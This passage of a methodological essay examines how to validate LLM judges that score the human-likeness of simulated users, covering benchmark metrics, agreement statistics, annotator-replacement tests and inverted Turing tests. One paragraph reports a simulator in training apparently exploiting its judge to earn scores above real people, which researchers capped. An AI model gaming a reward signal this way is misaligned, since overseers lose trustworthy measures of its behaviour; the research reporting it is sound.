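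Repeating a call adds little if the judge always picks the most probable next word. Repeats are more useful when they swap the order or reword the question, or when the judge samples its words at random. A second model may be a better use of the money. In the test with 65 transcripts, averaging the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average error of 1.45 points, compared with 1.60 for Opus 5 alone, but did not improve the rank correlation.

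### Three metrics for the same simulators

Hathidara and colleagues used three of these designs in one benchmark. They took 795 conversations with human users from four public datasets: 195 from ChatbotArena and 200 each from OASST1, ClariQ and QULAC. The first two datasets contain open-ended chat, and the other two focus on clarifying questions in searches for information. A language model summarized each user's goal, tone and behavior, and the simulator used that summary to play the user. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had the original conversation in its prompt and kept its replies close to that conversation.

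The first version, from January 2026, compared five simulators: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later version has six. Each simulated conversation ran for as many turns as the real one. This makes the two easier to compare, but a simulated user can't give up early, so the scores don't measure whether it would have.

| Metric | What the judge reads | What it returns | Default number of calls |
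|---|---|---|---|
| GTEval | The simulated and the real conversation, labeled | Similarity from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise Indistinguishability (PI) | The same two, unlabeled and in random order | A, B or Tie | 3 |
| Rubric-and-Reason (RNR) | The simulated conversation and a rubric | Yes or No | 2 |

Write d for a real conversation, d̂ for its simulated version, and c for the number of calls. The scores for one conversation are:

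- GTEval = (1/c) Σ J(d̂, d), where J is the judge's similarity score
- PI = (1/c) Σ v, where v is 1 if the judge picks the simulated user, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it picks the real user
- RNR = (1/c) Σ y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No

If the judge picks the simulated user once, declares a tie once and picks the real user once, PI is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. The benchmark averages each score over all conversations and reports how far the average PI is above or below 0.5.

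Hathidara and colleagues treat a higher score as better on all three metrics. But PI is named for indistinguishability, and a simulator that is truly indistinguishable from a real user scores 0.5. A judge that picks the simulated user as the human 90% of the time can tell the two apart as well as one that picks it 10% of the time, but has the labels backwards. This matters because the two leading simulators scored clearly above 0.5 on ClariQ and QULAC.

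Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a simulator on their judge's 1-to-7 score s. In early experiments, the judge came to rate the simulator as more human than real people, which they took as a sign that the simulator was exploiting the judge. They therefore set the reward to (min(s, 5) − 1)/6, so that scores above 5 did not increase the reward. People can make the same mistake as the judge: on chatbot conversations, human raters picked the finished simulator's reply over the real person's 57% of the time.

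The benchmark's prompts are also inconsistent about what counts as human. The PI prompt tells the judge to ignore the length of the user's messages, while the RNR rubric lists concise language first. Simulated users are often wordier than real ones, so the PI prompt excludes useful evidence that the RNR rubric includes.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, all three metrics ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 highest on every dataset. GPT-4o generally followed, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 came last. The agreement between metrics is somewhat reassuring, but one judge produced all the scores, so any preference it has could affect all three. The metrics also disagreed in a separate test of the effect of the goal summaries, where GTEval ranked GPT-4o above Claude Sonnet 4 and PI did the reverse.

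### Changing only the judge

Hathidara and colleagues then kept GPT-4o as both simulator and chatbot and changed only the judge. On ChatbotArena, the simulator's GTEval score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score. The sign of the PI results also depended on the judge. GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly preferred the simulated users to the real ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little preference or favored the real ones. Self-preference may be part of the reason, since OpenAI made both the simulator and the two judges that favored it.

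RNR scores were about 0.96 to 0.98 with GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges and about 0.79 to 0.82 with the others. Hathidara and colleagues conclude that RNR depends least on the choice of judge, which is true of the scores themselves. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 ruled against the simulator in only 2% to 4% of verdicts, while the other judges did so in 18% to 21%. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to differ.

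They recommend using several judges but used only Claude Sonnet 4 for their main results, because its scores were conservative and well spread out. Those properties are convenient but don't show that the scores are right. Better evidence comes from blinded expert annotators, who in the paper's first version scored 100 ChatbotArena conversations per metric, all from one simulator. In the latest version, the rank correlation between the judge and the annotators ranges from 0.607 to 0.697 for GTEval and from 0.532 to 0.671 for PI. Correlations of this size suggest that the judge can detect broad differences, but they give less reason to trust how it ranks two simulators with similar scores, especially when another judge might reverse the order.

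### Realism and vocabulary

The benchmark also measures how varied a user's vocabulary is, without using a judge. One of its three statistics, MATTR, moves a window of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) along the user's messages and averages the share of distinct tokens in each window. The other two, HD-D and Yule's K, measure variety and repetition in different ways. The benchmark then compares each value with those of real users on the same dataset:

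- z = (simulated user's value − human average) / human standard deviation

The best score is 0, which means that the simulated user's vocabulary is as varied as the average person's.

Judged realism turned out to be only weakly linked to these scores. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most realistic simulators on ClariQ according to the judge, yet its vocabulary there was more varied than real users'. On QULAC, every simulator's vocabulary was less varied than real users', including those of the two simulators that the judge scored highest. GPT-4o stayed closer to the human average but got only middling realism scores. (The human messages in QULAC are very short, which makes the vocabulary statistics less dependable there.)

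The simulator that returns one excellent transcript 1,000 times could still get a good vocabulary score. These statistics measure variety within a conversation, and that transcript could have exactly the average human vocabulary.

### Comparing a conversation with itself

Judges may favor wordy or polite users, and Hathidara and colleagues include two controls meant to reveal such biases. In the human-human control (HH), the judge compares a real conversation with itself. In the proxy-proxy control (PP), it compares a simulated conversation with itself. The benchmark then uses the two average scores as anchors to rescale the PI score:

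- calibrated score = (raw score − PP) / max(0.000001, HH − PP), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

For PI, neither control can detect a biased judge. Both positions contain the same text, so the judge's prompt is the same whichever copy the program counts as the simulated one. If the judge answers A or B, it picks that copy half the time by chance, and if it answers Tie, the score is 0.5. Both controls therefore have an expected score of 0.5 for any judge. For example, a judge that always favors the wordier user would pass, because the two users are equally wordy.

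Hathidara and colleagues note that a self-comparison should give about 0.5. But if both anchors are about 0.5, the formula divides by almost zero. The table shows the result when the anchors differ by 0.01 in either direction.

| Raw PI score | Calibrated score if HH = 0.51 and PP = 0.50 | Calibrated score if HH = 0.50 and PP = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
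| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

With the first pair of anchors, a raw score of 0.45 becomes (0.45 − 0.50)/0.01 = −5, which the formula raises to 0. A raw score of 0.52 becomes 2, which the formula lowers to 1. Two simulators that the judge rated almost equally human therefore get final scores of 0 and 1, while a simulator with a raw score of 0.90 gets the same final score as one with 0.52.

A gap of 0.01 between the anchors could easily arise by chance. With 200 conversations and three calls each, a judge that never answers Tie makes 600 random picks, and the standard error of their average is 0.5/√600, or about 0.02. The benchmark also saves the raw scores, which are the ones to use. The share of ties is the one useful figure from the self-comparisons, because a judge that picks one of two identical transcripts is reporting a difference that doesn't exist.

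GTEval's judge gives a score close to 1 when it compares a conversation with itself. This confirms that the judge recognizes identical text, but as an upper limit the score is higher than any second person would reach.

### Comparing two real people

A better control would compare two real people on the same task. The shop could pair real customers whose parcels were about equally late and give each pair to the judge as if one were simulated.

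For a similarity metric, comparing real customers with each other gives a realistic ceiling. Suppose that pairs of real customers score 0.60 on average and the simulator scores 0.55 against real customers (both figures are invented). The simulator is then almost as similar to a real customer as another real customer is, even though 0.55 would look mediocre against a ceiling of 1.

For a pairwise metric, the average over pairs of real people will again be 0.5, because each win for one person is a loss for another, so the useful result is each person's own win rate. If terse customers win only 20% of their comparisons with chatty ones, the judge is responding to chattiness, since all of the customers are human.

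If the shop still wants a scale from 0 to 1, it could set 1 at a win rate of 0.5 and set 0 at the win rate of a plainly bad simulator, such as an ordinary assistant model told to act as a customer. Suppose the bad simulator wins 10% of its comparisons with real customers and the new simulator wins 40%. The new simulator's rescaled score is then (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.75. If a simulator's raw win rate is well above 0.5, the shop should examine the judge more closely rather than give the simulator a perfect score.

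A rubric metric needs only single transcripts from real people. The RNR metric can also score the real conversations, which is the benchmark's most useful control. If 80% of real customers pass, a simulator with an 80% pass rate has matched them, and one with 98% has exceeded them. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on a judge that scored how well a reply fit the conversation and what was known about the user. On chatbot conversations, two simulators scored higher than the users' actual replies, so a higher score on that measure did not mean a more human reply.

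Pairing real people is difficult mainly because public chat logs rarely contain several people with the same task. The *Sim2Real* study had far more participants than tasks, and data collected on that scale could supply the pairs. The shop can find pairs more easily, since many of its customers have the same complaint.

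## Measuring agreement between the judge and human raters

To check whether the judge's scores match people's impressions, the shop needs people to rate the same transcripts. Pairs of real customers can reveal that a judge favors chatty people, but they can't test this match. Agreement with the human ratings is the main evidence of validity if the construct is perceived human-likeness, and only supporting evidence otherwise. In both cases, the result depends heavily on which statistic the shop calculates.

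### Five statistics

Suppose that the judge and one human rater each mark 100 transcripts as human-like or not (the figures are invented).

| | Rater: human-like | Rater: not human-like | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: human-like | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: not human-like | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is 82 + 2 = 84%, which sounds good. But two raters who each called a random 90% of transcripts human-like would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that there could be. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance:

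- κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

This reflects the judge's performance much more accurately, since the judge identified only 2 of the 10 transcripts that the rater considered not human-like. A judge that called every transcript human-like would have a higher percent agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

Kappa counts every disagreement equally. That suits yes-or-no labels but not a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty w, often the square of the difference between the two scores:

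- κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

Here o_ij is the share of transcripts that the judge scores i and the rater scores j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance.

Both kappas compare two raters who have rated the same transcripts. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if each of them rated only some of the transcripts:

- α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same transcript, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set. Disagreement can be measured as 0 for matching labels and 1 for different labels, or as the squared difference between scores.

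Spearman's rho compares only the order in which two raters rank the transcripts. If d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n is the number of transcripts, then without ties:

- ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

A five-point scale always produces ties, so tied transcripts each get the average of their ranks. Rho is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

The last column below shows a second invented case, in which a rater scores four transcripts 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

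| Statistic | When it fits | 100 yes-or-no labels | Judge always one point low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | As a plain description, next to another statistic | 84% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several raters, gaps in the data, any scale | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Spearman's rho | Only the ranking matters | 0.11 | 1.00 |

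A judge that always scores one point lower than the panel still ranks simulators in the same order, so the shop can use it for ranking. But if the shop rejects every simulator that the judge scores below 4, it will reject some that the panel would have passed.

Kappa also depends on the share of transcripts that are human-like. A judge that is right about 90% of the human-like transcripts and 90% of the others has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the sample is human-like, but 0.59 if 90% of it is. Kappas from samples with different shares are therefore not comparable, and conventional labels such as "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) can't replace a pass mark chosen for the intended use.

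### High correlations can hide large errors

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on judging whether an answer matched a reference answer. It first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human annotators, and 36 models passed. It then compared each model's kappa with the kappas between the annotators, and nine of the 36 failed. This second test is rough because three annotators make only three pairs, too few to show how much human agreement normally varies. But there is good reason to include it, since a judge that is consistently too harsh can still correlate almost perfectly with the annotators.

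*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* compared human ratings with those of a judge of user-likeness, GPT-5 Mini. Jeong and colleagues had a simulator write 200 requests to an assistant, covering 50 tasks, and varied how strongly they steered it (how far they shifted its internal activity towards a user's role). Thirty people rated 40 requests each, so six people rated every request. They and the judge scored the same three qualities: brevity, informality and information pacing (how much information is left for later messages). Overall, rho between the judge and the average human rating was 0.80.

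| Quality | Human mean, no steering → strongest | Judge mean, no steering → strongest | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2.29 → 4.15 | 1.80 → 4.18 | 0.798 |
| Informality | 2.18 → 3.32 | 1.02 → 1.50 | 0.439 |
| Information pacing | 2.23 → 3.83 | 2.08 → 4.50 | 0.754 |
| Overall | 2.23 → 3.77 | 1.63 → 3.39 | 0.800 |

Human ratings of informality rose by 1.14 points, but the judge's rose by only 0.48. The judge's average informality score for unsteered requests was 1.02, so it must have given almost all of them the lowest possible score. On the other two qualities, it exaggerated the change. These errors largely cancel in the overall score, which rose by 1.76 points for the judge and 1.54 for people. A team that looked only at the overall scores would conclude that the judge is a little harsh but otherwise fine, and would then get a badly wrong answer if it used the judge to check whether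 its simulator writes casually enough.

The variety of the requests also raises the overall correlation. Steering raised both sets of scores, so the differences between the four settings alone would produce a good correlation. Rho could be much lower among requests from a single setting, where telling them apart is harder and more like choosing between two good simulators.

The human raters were told that the study was about how human-like each message feels, but their instructions defined a score of 5 as short, casual and concise, with examples. The judge used the same three scales, so the agreement mostly shows that GPT-5 Mini and people can apply the same style guide. It is weaker evidence that people who had never seen the guide would find the high-scoring messages more human.

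Counting behaviors can go wrong in the same way. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated meetings and debates should contain misunderstandings, interruptions and evasive answers about as often as real ones do. Five annotators and a judge, o4-mini, marked ten types of such behavior in 1,080 turns from 36 conversations, some real and some simulated by GPT-4.1. Rho compares how many turns the judge and the annotators marked in each conversation.

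| Behavior | Rho, judge and humans | Rho, human and human | Turns marked by humans (average) | Turns marked by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 0.672 | 0.212 | 9.8 | 42 |
| Under-answering | 0.661 | 0.356 | 16.8 | 38 |
| Interruption | 0.673 | 0.728 | 33.4 | 12 |
| Repetition | 0.613 | 0.370 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.044 | 0.211 | 6.0 | 4 |

The judge's correlation with human raters is almost the same for unclear intent and for interruptions. Yet it marked more than four times as many turns as people did for unclear intent, and about a third as many for interruptions. Kamoi and colleagues note that the judge marks too many turns for unclear intent and under-answering, but they think it largely captures the overall trends. It may well be good enough to show that simulated meetings contain fewer of these behaviors than real ones, if it makes the same errors on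 both. But the builder of a simulator can't use it to measure how often people in real meetings interrupt each other.

In the last row, by contrast, the totals for logical contradiction are close, but the judge and the annotators found the contradictions in different conversations.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Whether a rho of 0.55 is good depends on how well people agree with one another, since no judge can agree closely with a panel whose members give unrelated answers. Kamoi and colleagues also had the five annotators and the judge rate 54 whole conversations from 1 to 10. For consistency, rho was 0.546 between the judge and the annotators and 0.521 among the annotators. For collaborativeness, the figures were 0.586 and 0.441.

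*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also compared judge-human agreement with agreement among humans, here on how well models imitate a specific person. Models read someone's past posts or conversations and wrote the next reply as that person. GPT-5, the judge, picked the reply most typical of the person from four candidates and scored the model's reply from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real one. Three annotators did both tasks for 50 items each. For the picking task, kappa was 0.646 between the judge and the annotators and 0.673 among the annotators. For the scores, rho was 0.591 between the judge and the annotators and 0.605 among the annotators. Du and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable.

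In the results from Kamoi and colleagues, the judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. This doesn't mean that the judge was better than a person. Random errors in either set of ratings lower a correlation, an effect called attenuation:

- observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × raters' reliability)

Matching human agreement is easier than it seems for a judge that always gives the same item the same score, because being more repeatable than a person can offset its systematic errors. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.49, which estimates the reliability of one person's ratings. A judge with no random error that perfectly tracked what people's ratings have in common would correlate at √0.49 = 0.70 with either person's ratings. If such a judge correlates at only 0.49, it matches the agreement between two people, but its correlation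 with what their ratings have in common is 0.49/0.70 = 0.70 rather than 1.

The formula can also show whether noisy human ratings explain a judge's low correlation with them. In the role-vector study, six people rated each request, and they agreed less on informality than on the other qualities. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the requests identically, was 0.432 for informality and 0.800 for brevity. With six raters, a W of 0.432 is equivalent to an average rho of about 0.32 between two raters. Averaging the six ratings cancels much of their random error and raises the reliability to about 0.74, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of √0.74 ≈ 0.86. GPT-5 Mini reached 0.439, so its low correlation on informality is mostly due to the judge or its prompt.

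### How wide the intervals are

With 50 items, most comparisons with human agreement are inconclusive. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a realistic result of 0.60. The intervals for kappa assume that both raters use each of two labels half the time.

| Transcripts | Interval for rho = 0.60 | Interval for kappa = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
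| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.68 |

By the same approximations, the intervals in *TwinVoice* are roughly 0.48 to 0.81 for the judge's kappa of 0.646 and 0.37 to 0.75 for its rho of 0.591. Kamoi and colleagues used 54 conversations, which gives intervals of roughly 0.33 to 0.71 for the judge's rho of 0.546 and 0.38 to 0.74 for its rho of 0.586. Both papers average over several annotators, which narrows the intervals somewhat. Even so, the gap of 0.027 between the two kappas in *TwinVoice* is far smaller than the uncertainty, so the judge could be clearly worse than a human annotator or slightly better.

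Skewed labels make the kappa estimate even less certain. In the invented example with 100 transcripts, the interval for the kappa of 0.11 runs from about −0.29 to 0.51, because only a handful of transcripts test whether the judge can recognize one that isn't human-like.

A team that wants to replace human raters with a judge therefore needs a test that the judge can fail, not just two figures that are close. The test also shouldn't be easier to pass with a small sample just because the intervals are wider.

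### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with each human annotator in turn, using the remaining annotators as the standard. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each transcript, measure how close Ana's rating is to those of the other annotators, and how close the judge's rating is. For labels, closeness is the share of the others who chose the same label. For scores, it depends on the typical distance from the others' scores.
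2. Calculate the share of transcripts on which the judge is at least as close as Ana, and the share on which Ana is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from Ana's share, because a judge is so much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
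4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than Ana's reduced share. If so, the judge wins against Ana.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge wins, and the judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose the judge is closer than Ana on 20 of 100 transcripts, Ana is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.75 and Ana's is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.60, and it does so significantly (p ≈ 0.01 before the correction). With an allowance of 0.15, it has to beat 0.65, and the result is not significant (p ≈ 0.07). A team could turn a failure into a pass by calling its annotators experts, so it should fix the allowance before it sees any results. In the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, nearly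 every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

The outcome also varied with the task. When given plain instructions with no worked examples, most of the six models passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed it on MT-Bench's expert comparisons of chatbot answers. MT-Bench is the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. The failures don't refute that conclusion, because the MT-Bench sample had only 120 items and barely two experts per item, so each judge's answer was often compared with only one expert's. A judge can fail a test like this because it is poor or because the sample is too small to show that it is good.

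A more serious weakness is that a useless judge can pass if the labels are skewed. In one set of summary ratings, the annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model, Mistral 7B, passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, while stronger models that spread their scores out failed. Calderon and colleagues note that a judge that always gave a 5 would also pass. They propose giving more weight to transcripts with rare labels. The shop would need to do this if its panel found 90% of the transcripts human-like.

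### Testing without shared annotators

The test assumes that the same few people rate all the transcripts, but crowdworkers often rate only a few items each. In the role-vector study, for example, nobody rated more than 40 of the 200 requests. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of the test for such data. It requires at least three human ratings per transcript but no record of who gave them.

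The program draws a random sample of the transcripts, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each one. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings. Then it replaces one of the three ratings for each transcript with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It does this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the rounds, the following holds:

- α with the judge + c × (1 − α of humans only) > α of humans only

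The allowance c is 0.1 by default, which lets disagreement grow by up to a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, alpha with the judge can fall to just above 0.56. Because the permitted drop in alpha adapts to the task, nobody has to decide whether the raters count as experts.

Omar and colleagues checked the method on simulated data, where they knew whether the judge was more accurate than the raters. The method accepted 88% of the better judges with 100 items and 98% with 200 items. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse ones. They also tested it on one real dataset, a set of photographs with known classifications. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

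They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Results depended more on the dataset than on the model, with every judge passing on restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness. Passing on one task is therefore little reason to trust the same model on another, including judging human-likeness, which was not tested.

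Both tests compare the ratings themselves instead of only their order, so they can catch a judge that ranks transcripts well but scores them too low. But both have the panel as their standard, which limits what a pass means:

- If people hardly agree at all, there is nothing for the judge to preserve. A judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.
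- A judge can pass by siding with the larger group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues tested them separately against 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed for Latinx raters. For the shop, the groups might be younger and older customers, who may have different ideas of how a person types.
- Neither test can detect an error that the judge and the panel share.

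*TwinVoice* has an example of shared errors. In another of its tasks, three annotators read a person's posts and picked that person's real reply from four candidates. They were right 64% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.690 among them. If their mistakes had been independent, kappa would have been only about 0.27. By a rough calculation, they must have picked the same wrong reply in at least an eighth of the items. GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, and its kappa with the annotators was 0.634. Judged by agreement alone, both the annotators and the model would seem good at this task.

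### Unstable human ratings

All of these methods assume that human ratings measure something. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the ratings often may not. They focus on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, but extend the argument to any evaluation that treats human judgments as the truth. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Other researchers found that people make up a preference on the spot, influenced by wording and order. People also read the same word differently, so "helpful" means informative to one rater and comforting to another.

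In two datasets of ratings of AI output, Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency shifted the results systematically. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the shop's panel were similarly inconsistent, a judge could agree with the panel's first answers but disagree with the answers the same people would give a week later. The judge could also disagree with them if the question were "Could a person have written this?" instead of "How human does this sound?"

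They propose four checks:

- Repeat some items in a later session. Ratings that change a lot suggest that the rater had no real opinion.
- Ask an equivalent question in different words. If the answers differ, the wording is partly producing them.
- Randomize the order of the items, to find raters who answer carelessly.
- Use several questions for each construct and compare how groups of raters answer them, to find out whether the groups understand the construct in the same way.

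The last check is necessary because the others can't detect when a rater interprets the question differently. A rater who always takes "human-like" to mean "informal" will give the same answers every time.

Unstable opinions are probably less of a problem for testing a judge of human-likeness than for the questions Ghafouri and colleagues studied, which were about preferences and harm and depend more on values. They accept that people probably have stable opinions when one answer is clearly better than another, and a transcript that reads like a company's help page is probably just as easy to rate. Instability should matter more for transcripts that could go either way, but the panel's average is still meaningful when individual raters waver. If a random shopper on a random day has a 70% chance of taking a customer for a person, that 70% measures how human the customer seems, and more ratings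 will estimate it more accurately. Random error of this kind only attenuates the measured agreement between the judge and the raters.

Wording is the greater threat, because adding raters doesn't remove its effect. If the ranking of simulators changes when the shop rewords the question, then "perceived human-likeness" is not specific enough, and the shop has to choose the wording that suits its purpose. It is also unclear whether the shop should discard inconsistent raters. The decision matters, since it changes 18.6% of verdicts, but that doesn't establish which set of verdicts is better, and a panel of only very consistent people may no longer represent online shoppers.

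### A procedure for the shop

The shop should recruit raters from the group whose impressions it wants to predict, here adult online shoppers, and give them and the judge the same question, scale and transcripts. Either replacement test needs at least three ratings per transcript, and more are better if people agree only loosely. For informality, where two people's ratings have an average correlation of 0.32, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.59, six about 0.74, and ten about 0.82. The shop could use the design of the role-vector study, which collected 1,200 ratings from thirty people who were paid £5.40 each, or £162 in total, though whole conversations take longer to read than that study's single requests.

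About 200 transcripts is a reasonable target. A hundred is often enough for the replacement tests but leaves wide intervals for the correlations. The sample should include transcripts from real customers and from every simulator the shop is considering, and cover each kind of customer, such as angry or vague ones. It should also include plenty of transcripts that people are likely to find machine-like, even if these are rare in practice, because otherwise the labels will be skewed. It should exclude any transcripts used to tune the judge's prompt. About 20 transcripts can appear again in a later session, and a random half of the raters can get a reworded question.

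Before collecting any ratings, the shop should write down which statistic it will rely on, what allowance it will make and what result would lead it to reject the judge. Afterwards it should report:

- who the raters were, what they were asked, and how many ratings each transcript received
- the full table of judge scores against human scores, or at least both averages for each simulator and each quality
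- agreement among the raters and between the judge and the raters, using the same statistic for both: alpha or weighted kappa if the scores themselves matter, and rho if only the ranking does
- rho within each simulator's transcripts as well as across all of them
- 95% intervals, calculated by resampling whole tasks if several transcripts share a task
- the result of a replacement test, with its allowance, for the whole panel and for any group of raters large enough to test
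- how far ratings changed on repeated transcripts and under the second wording

If the judge fails on only one quality, the shop can still use it to rate the others and have people rate that one. In the role-vector study, that would mean having people rate informality.

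## Testing the judge on transcripts known to be human or AI

Human raters can be wrong about who wrote a message, even if the shop recruits them carefully. If the shop wants to measure source distinguishability, it doesn't need their opinion, because it already knows which transcripts came from its chat logs and which from the simulator. It can hide the labels, ask the judge where each transcript came from, and count the correct answers.

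### The inverted Turing test

In a Turing test, a person decides whether a respondent, called the witness, is a human or a machine. In an inverted Turing test, the judge is a machine. Stuart Watt proposed the idea in 1996 as a test of "naive psychology", the tendency to recognize minds like one's own. In current versions, the machine judges the witness by reading a conversation that someone else had with it. When people do the same task, researchers call it a displaced Turing test.

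*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) quotes Watt's definition, under which a machine passes if it can tell humans from the machines that people recognize, but not from the machines that fool people. A machine that could identify AIs that people mistake for humans would therefore fail. Recent benchmarks mostly count correct answers, so their standard differs from Watt's whenever people make mistakes.

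### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges

Rathi and colleagues took 500 transcripts from an earlier online Turing test. The witness, meaning the party being questioned, was human in half of them. In the rest, it was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with various prompts, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that answers by matching keywords. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged every transcript, and 109 students judged 50 each.

The people who had held the original conversations were right about whether the witness was human or AI 64.8% of the time. The students were right 48.6% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. GPT-4 judged real people to be human in 34.8% of cases but judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 70.9%. The students also judged that witness to be human more often than real people, at 78% compared with 58.2%.

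GPT-4's verdicts were wrong 63.6% of the time, so reversing them all would have been almost as accurate as the original interrogators. The exception was ELIZA, which both models always recognized as a machine. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in one session and could see its earlier verdicts, though it wasn't told which were right. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 72%.

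The students and the original interrogators came from different populations, so the gap between them might have had little to do with reading transcripts instead of asking questions. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) repeated the study with one population and found a much smaller gap. Readers were right 60% of the time and interrogators 64%, not a significant difference. As a judge, GPT-4o did significantly worse than both. Readers judged one GPT-4o witness, told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people.

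### Inverse Turing Bench

Those judges are now several generations old. Newer models do much better, though mainly against witnesses that aren't trying hard to seem human.

The evidence comes from a larger Turing test with 284 participants, published in PNAS in May 2026. In each five-minute round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side, then picked the human. Some AI witnesses had a persona prompt describing a chilled-out, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human 73% of the time and LLaMA-3.1-405B 56% of the time. With GPT-4.5, then, they usually labeled the AI as human and the human as AI, as GPT-4 did in 2024. They picked both models far less often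 without the persona. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test* (2026) adds that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned these conversations into a test for automated judges. Each of its 557 items is a pair of transcripts from the same round, and the judge must identify the human witness. The prompt instructs the judge to ignore what the interrogator wrote. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, scored highest at 89.4%. The best language models were Claude Opus 4.6 at 77.9% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. People scored 54.6%. That figure appears to come from the verdicts of the original interrogators, who had the advantage of choosing the questions.

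| Judge | All 557 pairs | 286 pairs without a persona | 271 pairs with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of witnesses, because almost half of the pairs include a persona. A simulated customer always has some kind of persona, so the shop should expect Opus 4.6 to score closer to 59% than to 78%. Its 95% interval on pairs with a persona is about 53% to 65%, slightly better than guessing.

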